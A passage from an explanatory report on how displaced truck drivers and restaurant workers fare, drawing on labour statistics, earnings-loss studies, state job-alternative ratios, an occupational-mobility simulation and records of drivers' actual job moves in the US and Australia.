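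Among people displaced from transportation and material-moving occupations, 65.4% had found work, 12.7% were unemployed and 22.0% had left the labour force. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes people who had held their job for less than three years, the re-employment rate falls to 58.3%. The lower figure may be a better guide for truckload drivers, because in 2012 they had been with their employer for an average of 2.8 years, according to industry figures that Viscelli cites.

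Counting only long-held jobs seems to understate how many displaced restaurant workers find work again. Of those displaced from long-held jobs in restaurants and bars, 54.8% were working again and 37.1% had left the labour force. In leisure and hospitality as a whole, the re-employment rate rises from 55.3% to 67.6% when the Bureau includes people with shorter tenure. Long-serving staff are a small and probably unusual part of the restaurant workforce.

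The survey is weak evidence about pay in these industries. Of the people who lost full-time jobs in transportation and utilities, returned to full-time work and reported their old pay, 37,000 out of 54,000 were earning at least as much as before. In leisure and hospitality, the figure was 35,000 out of 54,000. Both shares are well above the national share of 49%, but they come from very few survey responses and include managers and office staff. They are a reason not to assume that the national figure applies to drivers and cooks, but they don't show that these workers usually avoid pay cuts.

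Because the survey leaves out the self-employed, it has even less to offer on owner-operators and most ride-hailing drivers.

### How economists measure lasting losses

Comparing someone's new pay with their old pay can understate the loss, because the person might have had raises if the job had continued. Economists therefore compare displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs:

Earnings loss = change in the earnings of people who stayed − change in the earnings of displaced workers

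Suppose two groups of drivers each earn $50,000 a year. Five years later, those who kept their jobs earn $58,000 and those who were displaced earn $46,000. The displaced drivers earn $4,000 a year less than they used to, but $12,000 less than they could have expected if they had kept their jobs.

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found long-term earnings losses averaging 25% a year. The data, described in the same researchers' *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993), came from Pennsylvania state records. The researchers compared workers who left declining firms between 1980 and 1986, after being there since at least 1974, with workers who stayed in their jobs.

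The workers' earnings started to fall before they left, so comparing their later earnings with those from their last year in the job would have understated the loss. Long-haul drivers' earnings could also fall early if their employer gives them fewer loads in the year before a layoff.

The 25% figure comes from people with at least six years at one employer, and many truckload drivers don't stay nearly that long. It probably applies better to less-than-truckload drivers, who averaged 7.9 years with their employer in the figures Viscelli cites, and to drivers in private carriage, who averaged 12.8. The figure may also be too low, because the researchers dropped observations in which workers had no earnings.

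Rose and Shem-Tov (2023), in *How Replaceable Is a Low-Wage Job?*, studied workers more like those in restaurants. They linked US census surveys to payroll records from 21 states and followed more than 230,000 people who worked full time for $15 an hour or less, in 2020 dollars. The sample included cooks and drivers, and workers did not need to have been in their jobs for long to be included.

Rose and Shem-Tov estimated what happened to low-paid workers who lost jobs they would otherwise have kept. To do this, they used firms that had suddenly cut their workforce while similar firms in the same area and industry had not. They could not simply compare workers who left with workers who stayed, because low-paid workers often leave jobs by choice.

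Six years later, job loss had reduced these workers' earnings by 13%, and they had lost more than $40,000 in total. Most of the loss came from working less. Four to six years after the cuts, they were 5.8 percentage points less likely to have a job, worked nearly a month less per year and worked three fewer hours a week. People who had earned $15 to $30 an hour lost a similar share, 17%, but mostly because their hourly pay was lower.

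Most truck drivers would probably fall into the higher-paid group and most fast-food staff into the lower-paid one, so truckers are more likely to end up in worse-paid jobs. A counter worker on $14.65 an hour has little hourly pay to lose, and is more likely to suffer from gaps between jobs and too few hours. But the study covered only full-time workers, so it may not apply to a student who works 15 hours a week.

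The reason the lower hourly pay lasts is less clear. In *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury studied people displaced during the Great Recession and also found that lower hourly wages caused most of the loss. Losing a job with an unusually generous employer accounted for only 11% of the workers' lost earnings. The researchers thought the main causes were the loss of skills specific to the old job, or of a particularly good match between worker and employer.

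Ride-hailing drivers are mostly missing from this research too. The payroll records that Rose and Shem-Tov used leave out self-employed people, so their results may not apply to someone who drives for Uber.

### How much of the loss comes from technology

Most of these workers lost their jobs for reasons other than automation. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) estimates that technology explains 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss.

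They measured technological change by how much more often employers asked for computer or software skills in online job advertisements in 2017 than in 2007. They then matched each occupation's score to the official survey of displaced workers and estimated an equation of this form:

Change in log earnings = constant + β × rise in software requirements + effect of other characteristics + error

Braxton and Taska's online appendix (2022) reports results for 6,742 displaced workers. When the rise in an occupation's software requirements was one standard deviation larger, a typical difference between occupations, workers earned about 3.4% less after job loss (β = −0.0345).

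Braxton and Taska attribute the losses to new skill requirements in the worker's old occupation. People without those skills move to lower-paying occupations where they can still use what they know. Among displaced workers who changed occupation, nearly 80% of those from the fastest-changing occupations moved to one with lower software requirements, compared with about 30% of those from the slowest-changing ones. Braxton and Taska found that people who switched occupation accounted for the larger losses.

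The 45% figure does not apply directly to truckers or restaurant staff, because transportation and food preparation were among the occupations where software requirements rose least. Automation that removes jobs is also a different kind of change. Occupations with rising software requirements did not, on average, shrink as a share of employment, so a worker who learned the software could often return to the same occupation. Learning new software won't help a long-haul driver return to trucking if the truck no longer needs anyone on board.

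Automation could cause bigger losses than the earlier studies found. Rose and Shem-Tov chose cases where one firm shrank while similar firms nearby did not, so the people it let go could apply to those firms. If many carriers adopt driverless trucks at about the same time, a displaced driver will have fewer similar jobs to apply for.

### When the losses would be smaller

Workers lose much more when they are laid off in a weak economy. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used US Social Security records to add up men's lost earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff, giving less weight to later years. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if they were laid off when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. At heavy-truck drivers' current median pay, those losses would be about $82,000 and $164,000.

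The men were under 50 and had held their jobs for at least three years, according to *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The estimates may therefore be too high for drivers who have just started. They also show that the loss is smaller in a strong economy, but even men displaced in good times lost well over a year's pay.

Age seems to affect displaced workers' chances of finding a job more than it affects how much pay they lose when they find one. In January 2026, 72.9% of people aged 25 to 54 who had lost a long-held job were working again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those aged 65 and over. But Jacobson and colleagues found that earnings losses depended only slightly on age, and Braxton and Taska found that technology had nearly the same effect on workers aged 25 to 44 as on those aged 45 to 65. A 60-year-old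 trucker may still cope better than a 40-year-old, because some older drivers can retire and the rest have fewer years of lower pay ahead.

Staying in the same occupation may also help, because a long-haul driver who moves to local trucking can use most of the same skills. But Viscelli's pay figures suggest that some local trucking jobs would still pay much less. Wage insurance could temporarily make up part of the difference.

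Annual pay comparisons also don't account for long-haul drivers' long hours. Federal rules limit them to about 60 hours a week, but Viscelli reports that many work 80 or more. Over a 50-week year, a truckload driver earning $46,641 for 60 hours a week makes about $15.50 an hour, while a delivery driver earning $35,610 for 40 hours a week makes about $17.80. Moving from truckload driving to delivery would therefore cut the driver's annual pay by 24% but raise hourly pay by about 15%.

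Port-style work would not offer the same advantage. Port drivers could usually go home at night, but their days were hardly shorter. In the surveys Viscelli reviewed, they worked an average of 59 hours a week, so an employee earning $35,000 made only about $12 an hour.

Some long-haul drivers would gladly accept lower annual pay for a 40-hour week and evenings with their family. For others, the long hours were the only way to earn enough without a degree. A driver who needs $46,641 a year for a mortgage and other bills would be about $11,000 short in the delivery job, even if the hourly rate is good.

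## The case that the receiving jobs will run short

The most pessimistic view is that there won't be enough vacancies, even for laid-off workers who would accept lower pay. Few jobs closely resemble truck driving, taxi driving or restaurant work, other people already hold most of them, and employers are automating some of them too. Some truckers could become train drivers, for example, but the railways could never hire 200,000 of them.

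### How many jobs resemble truck driving

In each of the 48 contiguous US states, Wang and colleagues counted the jobs that heavy-truck drivers might move into. They chose which jobs to count using the two methods mentioned earlier, statistical clustering and a skills search.

For the clustering method, Wang and colleagues condensed the 220 O*NET descriptors into 72 measures, each combining descriptors that tend to rise and fall together. A program then repeatedly joined the most similar occupations into groups. The finest level had 59 groups, and the researchers treated the other occupations in the truck drivers' group as alternatives.

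For the skills search, they used O*NET's search tool to find occupations that need the same skills as truck driving, such as monitoring and troubleshooting. They added occupations with similar tasks or in the same industry, for a total of 38, and then dropped those that take more than a little preparation. After removing duplicates and obsolete categories, they had 25 occupations from the two methods combined.

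| Kind of work | Occupations | Projected change in jobs, 2019–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, oil and gas | 7, including roof bolters and derrick operators | −16% to +31% |
| Rail | 6, including locomotive engineers and conductors | −7% to +5% |
| Boats and ships | 3, including sailors | 0% to +1% |
| Lifting and loading | 3, including crane operators | −5% to +2% |
| Vehicle repair and inspection | 3, including body repairers | +2% to +5% |
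| Other | Logging equipment operators, structural ironworkers, passenger-vehicle drivers | −13% to +5% |

Wang and colleagues then calculated a ratio for each state:

Alternative ratio = jobs in the alternative occupations ÷ heavy-truck driving jobs

Under the clustering method, Nevada has the highest ratio of alternative jobs to truck drivers, at 31 for every 100. If more than 31% of Nevada's drivers lost their jobs, there would be fewer alternative jobs than displaced drivers. Only 27 states have enough alternatives if 10% of drivers are displaced, only five do if 20% are, and none do if 35% are.

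The skills search looks far more hopeful, with enough alternatives in 30 states even if half of all drivers are displaced. But many of those alternative jobs are in driving passenger vehicles, a category that includes taxi and shuttle drivers. In Connecticut they make up more than four-fifths of the total. The state ratios allow a recount without them:

| Share of heavy-truck drivers displaced | States with enough jobs, clustering | States with enough jobs, skills search | States with enough jobs, skills search without passenger-vehicle drivers |
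|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0 | 42 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Only Louisiana, which employs many sailors and marine oilers, remains at 50%. Wang and colleagues kept passenger-vehicle drivers on the list because they expected trucks to become driverless before passenger cars. Now that robotaxis carry riders in several US cities, taxi work looks like a poor alternative for truckers.

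The shortage is worst in some of the states that rely most on trucking. Heavy-truck driving is more than twice as common in Arkansas, Nebraska and Wyoming as it is nationally. Under the skills search, Nebraska has only 20 alternative jobs for every 100 truck drivers and Arkansas has 32. Wyoming has 74, probably because of its mines and oilfields. Wang and colleagues were especially concerned about the middle of the country and named Minnesota, Iowa and Missouri, but their skills-search ratios are lower in Nebraska, Iowa and Tennessee than in Minnesota or Missouri. Drivers could move to another state, but many would be reluctant.

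Wang and colleagues concluded that the alternatives pay less than trucking, but their state figures are mixed. In 2020, locomotive engineers and crane operators earned more than truckers in most states, and in Nebraska locomotive engineers' median pay was $34,760 higher. Passenger-vehicle drivers earned a median of $32,320 nationally, compared with truckers' $47,130. So some alternatives would pay more than trucking, but there are few of them, and official projections at the time showed employment of locomotive engineers falling by 4% over the decade.

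#### What the ratios leave out

The ratios include jobs that people already hold, which makes the alternatives look more plentiful than they are. Suppose a state has 10,000 truck drivers and 5,000 alternative jobs, and a tenth of those jobs open up each year, for a total of 5,000 openings over a decade. If 5,000 truckers lost their jobs in that time, there would be one opening for each of them, but only if nobody else applied.

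However, the ratios don't account for attrition in trucking, so a limit of 35% or 50% is much more worrying if the jobs disappear in three years than in fifteen.

Displacement on that scale would also go beyond long-haul work, where estimates of the jobs at risk range from 294,000 to about 528,500, or 16% to 29% of heavy-truck drivers in 2017. If 29% of drivers in every state lost their jobs, only Nevada would have enough alternative jobs under the clustering method, but 44 states would under the skills search. The choice of method matters more here than the forecast of job losses, and Wang and colleagues say they can't tell which method is closer to reality.

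### Why some workers get stuck

A simple count of jobs also leaves out how displaced workers affect each other. *Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) studies this effect by simulating the US labour market as a network of 464 occupations. The links between occupations come from a government survey of workers who changed occupation between 2010 and 2017. The more often cooks became delivery drivers in those years, for example, the more often cooks in the simulation apply for delivery jobs.

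Each round of the simulation represents 6.75 weeks, according to the settings that del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues published in *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), an earlier version of the study. A round has four steps:

1. In every occupation, 1.6% of workers lose their jobs at random, and employers open new vacancies equal to 1.2% of the workforce.
2. If an occupation has more jobs than employers now want, they lay off extra people. If it has fewer, they open extra vacancies. Either way, they close about 16% of the gap.
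3. Each unemployed person applies for one job.
4. Each employer with applicants picks one at random. Everyone else stays unemployed, and vacancies without applicants stay open.

The number of vacancies and the record of past moves both affect where people apply:

Chance of applying to occupation B = (vacancies in B × weight of the link to B) ÷ (sum of the same product for all occupations)

Workers' links to their own occupation have a weight of 0.55. Past moves determine how the other 0.45 is divided between the rest.

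An automation shock changes how many jobs employers want in each occupation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's estimates of the probability that computers could take over each occupation, and treated each probability as the share of working hours that would disappear. They assumed that everyone's hours would fall so that the total number of jobs stayed the same. For example, suppose two occupations have 100 workers each, and machines take over 80% of the hours in one and 20% in the other. Half of all the hours remain. If the 200 workers share them equally, the first occupation needs 40 people and the second needs 160. In the simulation, this kind of shift takes 30 years, with most of it happening in about ten.

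With the real network of moves between occupations, unemployment rises from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7%, even though the total number of jobs doesn't change. If workers could move equally easily between all occupations, it would rise only from 4.1% to 4.7%. Long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks out of work) rises from 2.1% to 2.6% with the real network and hardly changes with free movement.

#### A small example

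An example with three occupations, invented numbers and simplified link weights shows how this happens. Trucking and taxi driving are both shrinking, and each has 100 unemployed workers and 10 vacancies. Delivery driving is growing, with 20 unemployed workers and 90 vacancies. Truckers and delivery drivers both have links of equal weight to trucking and delivery. Taxi drivers have links of equal weight to taxi driving and trucking, but no link to delivery.

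There are nine times as many delivery vacancies as trucking vacancies, so nine out of ten truckers apply for delivery work. Taxi drivers split evenly between taxi driving and trucking.

| Unemployed workers | Apply to trucking (10 vacancies) | Apply to taxi driving (10 vacancies) | Apply to delivery (90 vacancies) | Hired in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 truckers | 10 | 0 | 90 | 54 |
| 100 taxi drivers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 18 |
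| 20 delivery drivers | 2 | 0 | 18 | 11 |

Truckers and taxi drivers have lost the same number of jobs, but truckers are three times as likely to find work. Competition from truckers also hurts delivery drivers, even though their occupation is growing. Those who apply for delivery jobs have a 58% chance of getting one, compared with about 91% if no truckers had applied. About 27 delivery jobs stay empty because some employers get several applicants and others get none, even though 82 taxi drivers are still out of work. If everyone could apply anywhere, employers would fill about 95 jobs in this round instead of 83.

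In the full simulation, dispatchers and pharmacy aides have almost the same estimated risk of automation, about 72%. But long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by 17% among pharmacy aides, who can more easily move into growing occupations. Long-term unemployment also rises among childcare workers and electricians, whose own jobs are fairly safe, because displaced people from other occupations compete with them. The limits on moving between occupations are more likely to harm low-paid workers. Dworkin (2019), in *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs*, linked jobs by the skills they require and found that these links made automation harder on workers in some sectors and easier on workers in others.

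#### How much the simulation proves

The simulation suggests that automating similar occupations at the same time is especially harmful. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suspected that workers got trapped because neighbouring occupations in the network tend to have similar automation risks. They tested this by shuffling the risks randomly between occupations, and the results supported it.

But the size of the effect depends heavily on which forecast of automation is used. Under Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates, automation doesn't noticeably change overall unemployment, because it affects most occupations to a similar degree and fewer people have to switch. Frey and Osborne's estimates also describe what computers could technically do, and employers may not find all of that automation worth paying for.

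The simulation has no wages or geography. A delivery firm with 27 empty jobs would probably raise its pay or consider a taxi driver, so real shortages of applicants might not last as long as the simulated ones. Ignoring geography has the opposite effect, because a simulated driver in Nebraska can take a job in Florida as easily as one across town.

The main results also can't show an overall shortage of jobs, because Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues held the total number of jobs constant and studied only how hard it is to move from one job to another. When they let the total fall, automation displaced more workers in every occupation.

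### How many jobs the likely destinations will add

Forecasts of job growth give a rough idea of how many displaced workers other jobs could absorb. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that the US economy will add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, an increase of 3.5%, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade. Private healthcare and social assistance would account for 2.2 million of the new jobs. Home health and personal care aides alone would account for 847,300, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026).

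The table below also uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hand Laborers and Material Movers*, for warehouse and stockroom work, and its *Construction Laborers and Helpers*. The delivery and repair figures come from the bureau's older *Most new jobs* (2025) and *Occupations with the most job growth*, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest.

| Possible destination | Net new jobs over the decade | Median annual pay |
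|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides (2025–35) | 847,300 | $34,900 (2024) |
| Hand labourers and material movers (2025–35) | 288,900 | $38,220 (2025) |
| Construction labourers and helpers (2025–35) | 108,600 | $46,680 (2025) |
| Light-truck drivers, mostly delivery (2024–34) | 78,900 | $44,140 (2024) |
| General maintenance and repair workers (2023–33) | 81,800 | $48,620 (2024) |
| Industrial machinery mechanics (2023–33) | 73,800 | $63,760 (2024) |

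Together these occupations add about 1.5 million jobs, more than half of them in care. Of these occupations, only machinery mechanics earn more than heavy-truck drivers, whose median pay is $58,640. Every job in the table pays more than fast-food counter work, which would pay about $30,500 for a full-time year. The lack of well-paid jobs is therefore mainly a problem for truckers.

There are far more openings than new jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 904,200 openings a year for hand labourers and material movers, about 97% of them to replace people who leave. It also expects 137,000 a year for construction labourers, and last year it projected 765,800 a year for care aides. Waschik and colleagues expect employers to lay off 11,000 long-haul drivers in the worst year, far fewer than the openings in any of these occupations.

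Replacement openings don't necessarily make room for everyone, because displaced drivers compete for them with school leavers and other applicants. This competition matters little when thousands of people are displaced, but it could matter a lot with millions. If automation eliminated a third of the 16 million driving and food-service jobs over ten years, the loss would be about 5.3 million jobs, almost as many as the whole economy is expected to add. The growing labour force already needs many of those new jobs.

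The projections can't show whether there will be enough jobs, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment in the final year. It also assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace and warns that, if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The forecast of plentiful jobs elsewhere comes from a scenario in which automation doesn't shrink driving or food service.

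#### Destinations that are automating too

Job prospects are uneven within warehouse work, one destination for these workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 250,700 more stockers and order fillers by 2035, 87% of the growth among hand labourers and material movers, because online shoppers' orders need preparing. The bureau expects 27,500 fewer hand packers and 5,500 fewer machine feeders, partly because machines will do more of this work. High-speed conveyors and sorting systems are also limiting growth in other warehouse jobs.

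Wang and colleagues assumed that the alternative occupations would not change by the time driverless trucks arrived. They acknowledged that the shortage could be worse than they estimated if other technologies disrupt those jobs at the same time. For truckers, this risk is greatest in other driving jobs, because some of the technology that automates a truck may also work in a taxi or van.

#### Competition from office workers

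Drivers and restaurant staff may also have to compete with people who have lost office jobs to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, the most of any major occupational group, and names AI-powered tools as one of the causes. It also expects sales employment to fall by 1.4%.

These forecasts of lost jobs don't show that office clerks are already applying to warehouses, and many of the office jobs could disappear through retirement. Even if one person looked for care work for every office job lost, that would be about 75,000 people a year, a tenth of the annual openings for care aides.

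Office workers might not want the same jobs either. Material recording clerks, who track stock and shipments, earned a median of $47,600 in 2025. Moving to manual warehouse work would cut their pay by about 20%, so most would probably try other office jobs first. Competition seems more likely for jobs such as medical assistant, which pays a median of $44,200 and might also suit a waiter or driver who wants to retrain.

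The threat would be greater if AI replaced office workers faster than the Bureau expects, which is quite possible given its assumption about the pace of technology. If office losses were three times as large, about 226,000 people a year might need other work. Drivers would then compete with more applicants for the jobs they were counting on, as electricians and childcare workers do in the simulation.

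### The reply: people move further, and new jobs appear

The most pessimistic forecasts of a shortage depend on narrow lists of alternative jobs. Neither of Wang and colleagues' methods includes delivery drivers, warehouse labourers or construction labourers, although all are plausible jobs for a former trucker. The United States had about 1.1 million light-truck drivers in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Including them would raise the national ratio by about 0.5, which is more than the clustering method gives for any state. The 6.9 million hand labourers and material movers would add about three jobs for every heavy-truck driver.

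The two methods also treat heavy-truck driving as a single occupation, so they can't count a move from long-haul to local trucking.

A longer list of receiving jobs weakens the case for a shortage, but most of the added jobs pay less than trucking, so many truckers would probably earn less after moving. A trucker on the median wage who became a hand labourer would lose about 35% of their annual pay.

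The other part of the reply is that automation creates demand for new work. Cheaper freight and meals leave customers with more money to spend on other things. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that automation has not caused persistently high unemployment over the long run. Working hours have fallen and people have moved into new occupations. Driverless trucks could also create jobs missing from any list of occupations made before they arrived, such as operating vehicles remotely.

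This is a good reason to doubt that work in general will run out, but it is weaker evidence about where a particular driver will go, since many of the new jobs require skills that drivers don't have. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for AI to help add 926,700 jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, but few truckers are qualified to work as data scientists. Solar installers and wind-turbine technicians are among the fastest-growing occupations, yet together they will add fewer than 15,000 jobs. Drivers could still benefit if other people moved into the new jobs and left vacancies behind.

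The historical argument also depends on machines leaving enough work that people can do. Earlier machines usually replaced workers in some occupations while other occupations grew. If AI and robots became able to do most jobs at about the same time, displaced workers would have fewer occupations to move into, and machines might also do the work created by new demand.

### The facts that divide the three views

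The three predictions disagree about several things that researchers can measure:

- **How fast do the jobs disappear?** Attrition can take care of most gradual cuts, but faster ones would put many more people in search of work at once.
- **Which jobs do people actually take?** If former truckers mostly enter the 25 occupations on Wang and colleagues' list, places could run out quickly. If they spread across warehouses, building sites and dozens of other workplaces, an absolute shortage is much less likely.
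- **What do those jobs pay, by the hour as well as by the year?** Even if nearly everyone finds work, a large and lasting fall in hourly pay would support the prediction of worse-paid jobs.
- **Are the destinations growing after other applicants are counted?** Rising employment in care or delivery helps displaced drivers only if vacancies grow faster than the number of office workers, school leavers and other people who want them.

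## Which jobs truck drivers have moved into

US truck drivers who changed occupation between 2003 and 2017 moved into many kinds of work, including freight handling, construction, clerical work and management. No broad group of occupations took in as many as a fifth of them. This variety makes a shortage of jobs for former drivers less likely than the short lists of similar jobs suggest. But most of these drivers probably left by choice, and a laid-off driver may not have the same options.

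### US moves between 2003 and 2017

Burks and Monaco tracked drivers' job changes using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. Interviewers question each household for four months, stop for eight, and return for another four. They ask about occupation and industry in the fourth month of each four-month period, so researchers can compare a person's job a year apart. Burks and Monaco compared only men, aged 20 to 65, because women made up less than 5% of drivers.

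About 22% of drivers had changed occupation after a year. The rate was 18% in for-hire carriage, which here includes all transport and warehousing firms, and 29% in private carriage. Both are well above the roughly 10% that official projections imply for heavy-truck drivers, partly because the survey groups heavy-truck, delivery and sales drivers together. Burks and Monaco left out industries with few heavy trucks, but some delivery drivers remained in the sample. In private carriage, drivers were much less likely to change occupation if their industry relied on heavy trucks, so the rate for heavy-truck drivers is probably well below 22%. Some apparent moves may also be the same job described differently in the two interviews.

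The drivers who changed occupation went to these kinds of work:

| New occupation | Share of for-hire leavers | Share of private-carriage leavers |
|---|---|---|
| Other transport and material moving | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| Management | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| Office and administrative support | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Construction and extraction | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Service | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| Production | 8.9% | 8.3% |
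| Installation, maintenance and repair | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| Sales | 6.5% | 12.0% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Professional | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Of the for-hire drivers who changed occupation, 56.3% still worked in transport and warehousing a year later, typically as freight handlers, dispatchers, mechanics or transport managers. These jobs suit former drivers, who already know the work and often the people. But the jobs may become less secure if automation spreads, because a carrier with fewer drivers probably needs fewer people to schedule and supervise them.

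Only 5.5% of drivers who left private carriage went into transport and warehousing. More went into construction (18.1%), retail (16.0%) and manufacturing (15.5%), industries where private-carriage drivers often work. Those who went into construction became labourers, carpenters, highway maintenance workers and heavy machinery operators. Those who went into manufacturing became labourers, assemblers, machinists, supervisors and sales representatives.

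Despite the rapid growth of care work, hardly any went into healthcare, which took 1.7% of for-hire leavers and 1.4% of private-carriage leavers.

The management figure needs some caution. Some drivers are promoted to run a depot or a fleet. But Burks and Monaco found that the managers who moved in the other direction, into truck driving, included people listed as chief executives. Some of them may have run tiny trucking businesses, and others may not have changed jobs at all.

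Drivers tended to leave for the same kinds of work that new drivers came from. Of the people entering private-carriage driving, 18.3% came from construction, and 16.8% of those leaving went into it. Some of the leavers may therefore have been construction workers who drove a truck for a year or two and went back, though the survey covers too short a period to show this. A trucker with 20 years on the road, by contrast, has no recent trade to return to.

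#### Moves between trucking firms

In the same survey, about 7% of for-hire drivers had moved to private carriage a year later (9% of those still driving), while 18% had left driving. This shift matters because for-hire drivers are more likely than private-carriage drivers to do long-haul work.

Almost the same number of drivers moved from private to for-hire carriage as moved the other way. If driverless trucks eliminated many for-hire jobs, fewer private-carriage drivers could move to for-hire work, so private carriers would have fewer vacancies for laid-off long-haul drivers than past moves suggest.

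### Why the moves are an uncertain guide to layoffs

Most drivers who changed occupation had probably not lost their jobs. Burks and Monaco counted only people who were working at both interviews, so their figures leave out drivers who were laid off and still unemployed a year later, retired early, or went on disability benefits. The percentages in the table therefore describe drivers who had found other work, and can't show how many displaced drivers would find it.

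The survey also loses people who move, because interviewers return to the same address rather than following the person. Burks and Monaco could match only about 70% of people to a second interview. Drivers who moved to another town for a new job are mostly missing, so the figures may understate how many drivers switch to industries that often require relocation, such as oil and gas.

Pay seems to have influenced who left, which is consistent with drivers leaving by choice. Burks and Monaco compared each driver's pay with average pay in the occupation he entered or, if he kept driving, in the occupations that leavers typically entered. In private carriage, an expected raise of at least 15% increased the odds of leaving by 41%. In for-hire carriage, the estimated increase was 17%, but it could have been due to chance.

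An expected pay cut of 15% or more made almost no difference to the odds of leaving in either group. Some drivers may have accepted lower pay in exchange for shorter hours or more time at home. Others may have lost their jobs and taken whatever work they could find. A driver's move to another occupation is therefore not evidence that the new job paid as well as trucking.

In the survey, Burks and Monaco found that 35% of unemployed truck drivers were still unemployed a year later, compared with 39% of unemployed men from blue-collar jobs. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable, and some of those no longer counted as unemployed may have stopped looking for work. Truckers' unemployment rate was clearly lower, at 5.5% over the whole period against 8.1% for blue-collar men. In the recession years of 2008 and 2009 it rose to 8.2%, still below the blue-collar rate of 10.9%.

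Unemployed truckers have not had unusual trouble finding work in the past, but they could usually look for another trucking job then.

### What draws drivers to particular jobs

In *Truck drivers and automation*, Bratanova, Mason and colleagues (2025) studied why some occupations attract more Australian truck drivers than others. They scored every occupation for its similarity to truck driving, then tested whether more drivers moved into the more similar occupations.

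#### The similarity score

O*NET rates each occupation on 35 skills, 52 abilities and 33 types of knowledge. Each of these has a level, meaning how much of it the job requires, and an importance. Bratanova and colleagues matched these US ratings to Australian occupations and added up the gaps between each occupation and truck driving:

Difference = sum, over all skills, abilities and knowledge types, of (gap in level + gap in importance)

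They then converted the total into a score from 0 to 100:

Similarity = 100 × [1 − (difference − smallest difference) ÷ (largest difference − smallest difference)]

Truck driving scores 100 and the least similar occupation scores 0. If the least similar occupation had a total difference of 400 and bus driving had one of 100, bus driving would score 75. That would mean bus driving differs from truck driving a quarter as much as the least similar occupation does, not that a trucker already has 75% of the skills a bus driver needs.

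The formula treats a gap the same way in either direction. A packing job scores lower for requiring less of an ability than trucking does, just as another job scores lower for requiring more. But the packing job would be much easier to start for someone who needs work quickly.

The average occupation scored 38. Seventeen scored 70 or more, the level that Bratanova and colleagues treated as needing relatively little retraining:

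| Score | Occupations |
|---|---|
| 78 | Crane, hoist and lift operators |
| 76 | Delivery drivers |
| 75 | Bus and coach drivers; earthmoving plant operators; train and tram drivers |
| 74 | Railway track workers; drillers, miners and shot firers (who set off explosives) |
| 73 | Other construction and mining labourers; deck and fishing hands; agricultural, forestry and horticultural plant operators |
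| 72 | Forklift drivers; other mobile plant operators; paving and surfacing labourers; engineering production workers |
| 71 | Packers; metal engineering process workers |
| 70 | Forestry and logging workers |

The scores are so close that their order means little, and they don't account for vacancies. Crane operation ranks first but offers few jobs.

#### Which factors predicted real moves

Bratanova and colleagues then counted how many truck drivers moved into each occupation in each year from 2016–17 to 2021–22. The average was 17 a year, but the largest count was 691. They fitted an equation of this form:

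log(expected moves) = constant + effects of location, similarity, number of jobs, qualifications and pay + occupation effect + year effect + log(number of truck drivers)

Each result is a rate ratio, the number by which expected moves are multiplied when one factor rises and the others stay the same. If 17 drivers a year would normally enter an occupation, a rate ratio of 2 means that about 34 would after the factor rises.

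| Factor | Increase being tested | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Jobs much more concentrated in the regions where truckers work | 6.22 | 4.34–8.91 |
| Similarity | A rise equal to about half the range in the data | 4.81 | 2.99–7.74 |
| Number of jobs | About 97,000 more | 2.48 | 2.04–3.01 |
| Qualifications | Formal requirements no higher than for trucking, instead of higher | 2.00 | 1.24–3.22 |
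| Pay | About AU$64,000 more a year | 1.77 | 1.36–2.30 |

Each increase, except the one for qualifications, is two standard deviations, roughly the gap between an occupation well below average and one well above it. The pay result is therefore weaker than it looks. By the same equation, an occupation paying AU$10,000 more would attract only about 9% more truckers. This doesn't necessarily mean that drivers care little about money, since the model covers every occupation, including highly paid professions that few truckers could enter.

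Location has the largest rate ratio, but its confidence interval overlaps with the one for job similarity, so the study doesn't establish which matters more. It does show that a similar job is much less useful to drivers if it is in a different location.

Even after accounting for the five factors, Bratanova and colleagues found large differences in how popular occupations were with truckers. An occupation one standard deviation more popular than the factors predicted attracted almost five times as many truckers as expected, an effect about as large as that of similarity. The researchers had no data on employers' hiring preferences or on what drivers wanted, and either could explain some of these differences.

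As in the United States, most of the drivers who made these moves had not been displaced. Trucking was expanding in Australia, and Jobs and Skills Australia's *Data on Occupation Mobility* (2024), which uses tax returns, lists truck driving among the ten occupations with the largest net gains of workers from other occupations in 2020–21. The rate ratios therefore describe where drivers went when they could have stayed in trucking.

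### Recommended jobs and actual moves

Bratanova and colleagues recommended jobs for truck drivers in four Australian cities based on each job's pay, growth, availability and similarity to truck driving. They gave the highest priority to driving buses and coaches and to operating earthmoving machines such as excavators. In Melbourne, Perth and Sydney, bus drivers' median pay was the same as truck drivers', and earthmoving operators' was 18% higher. In Brisbane, earthmoving operators earned the same as truck drivers, and bus drivers earned 18% less.

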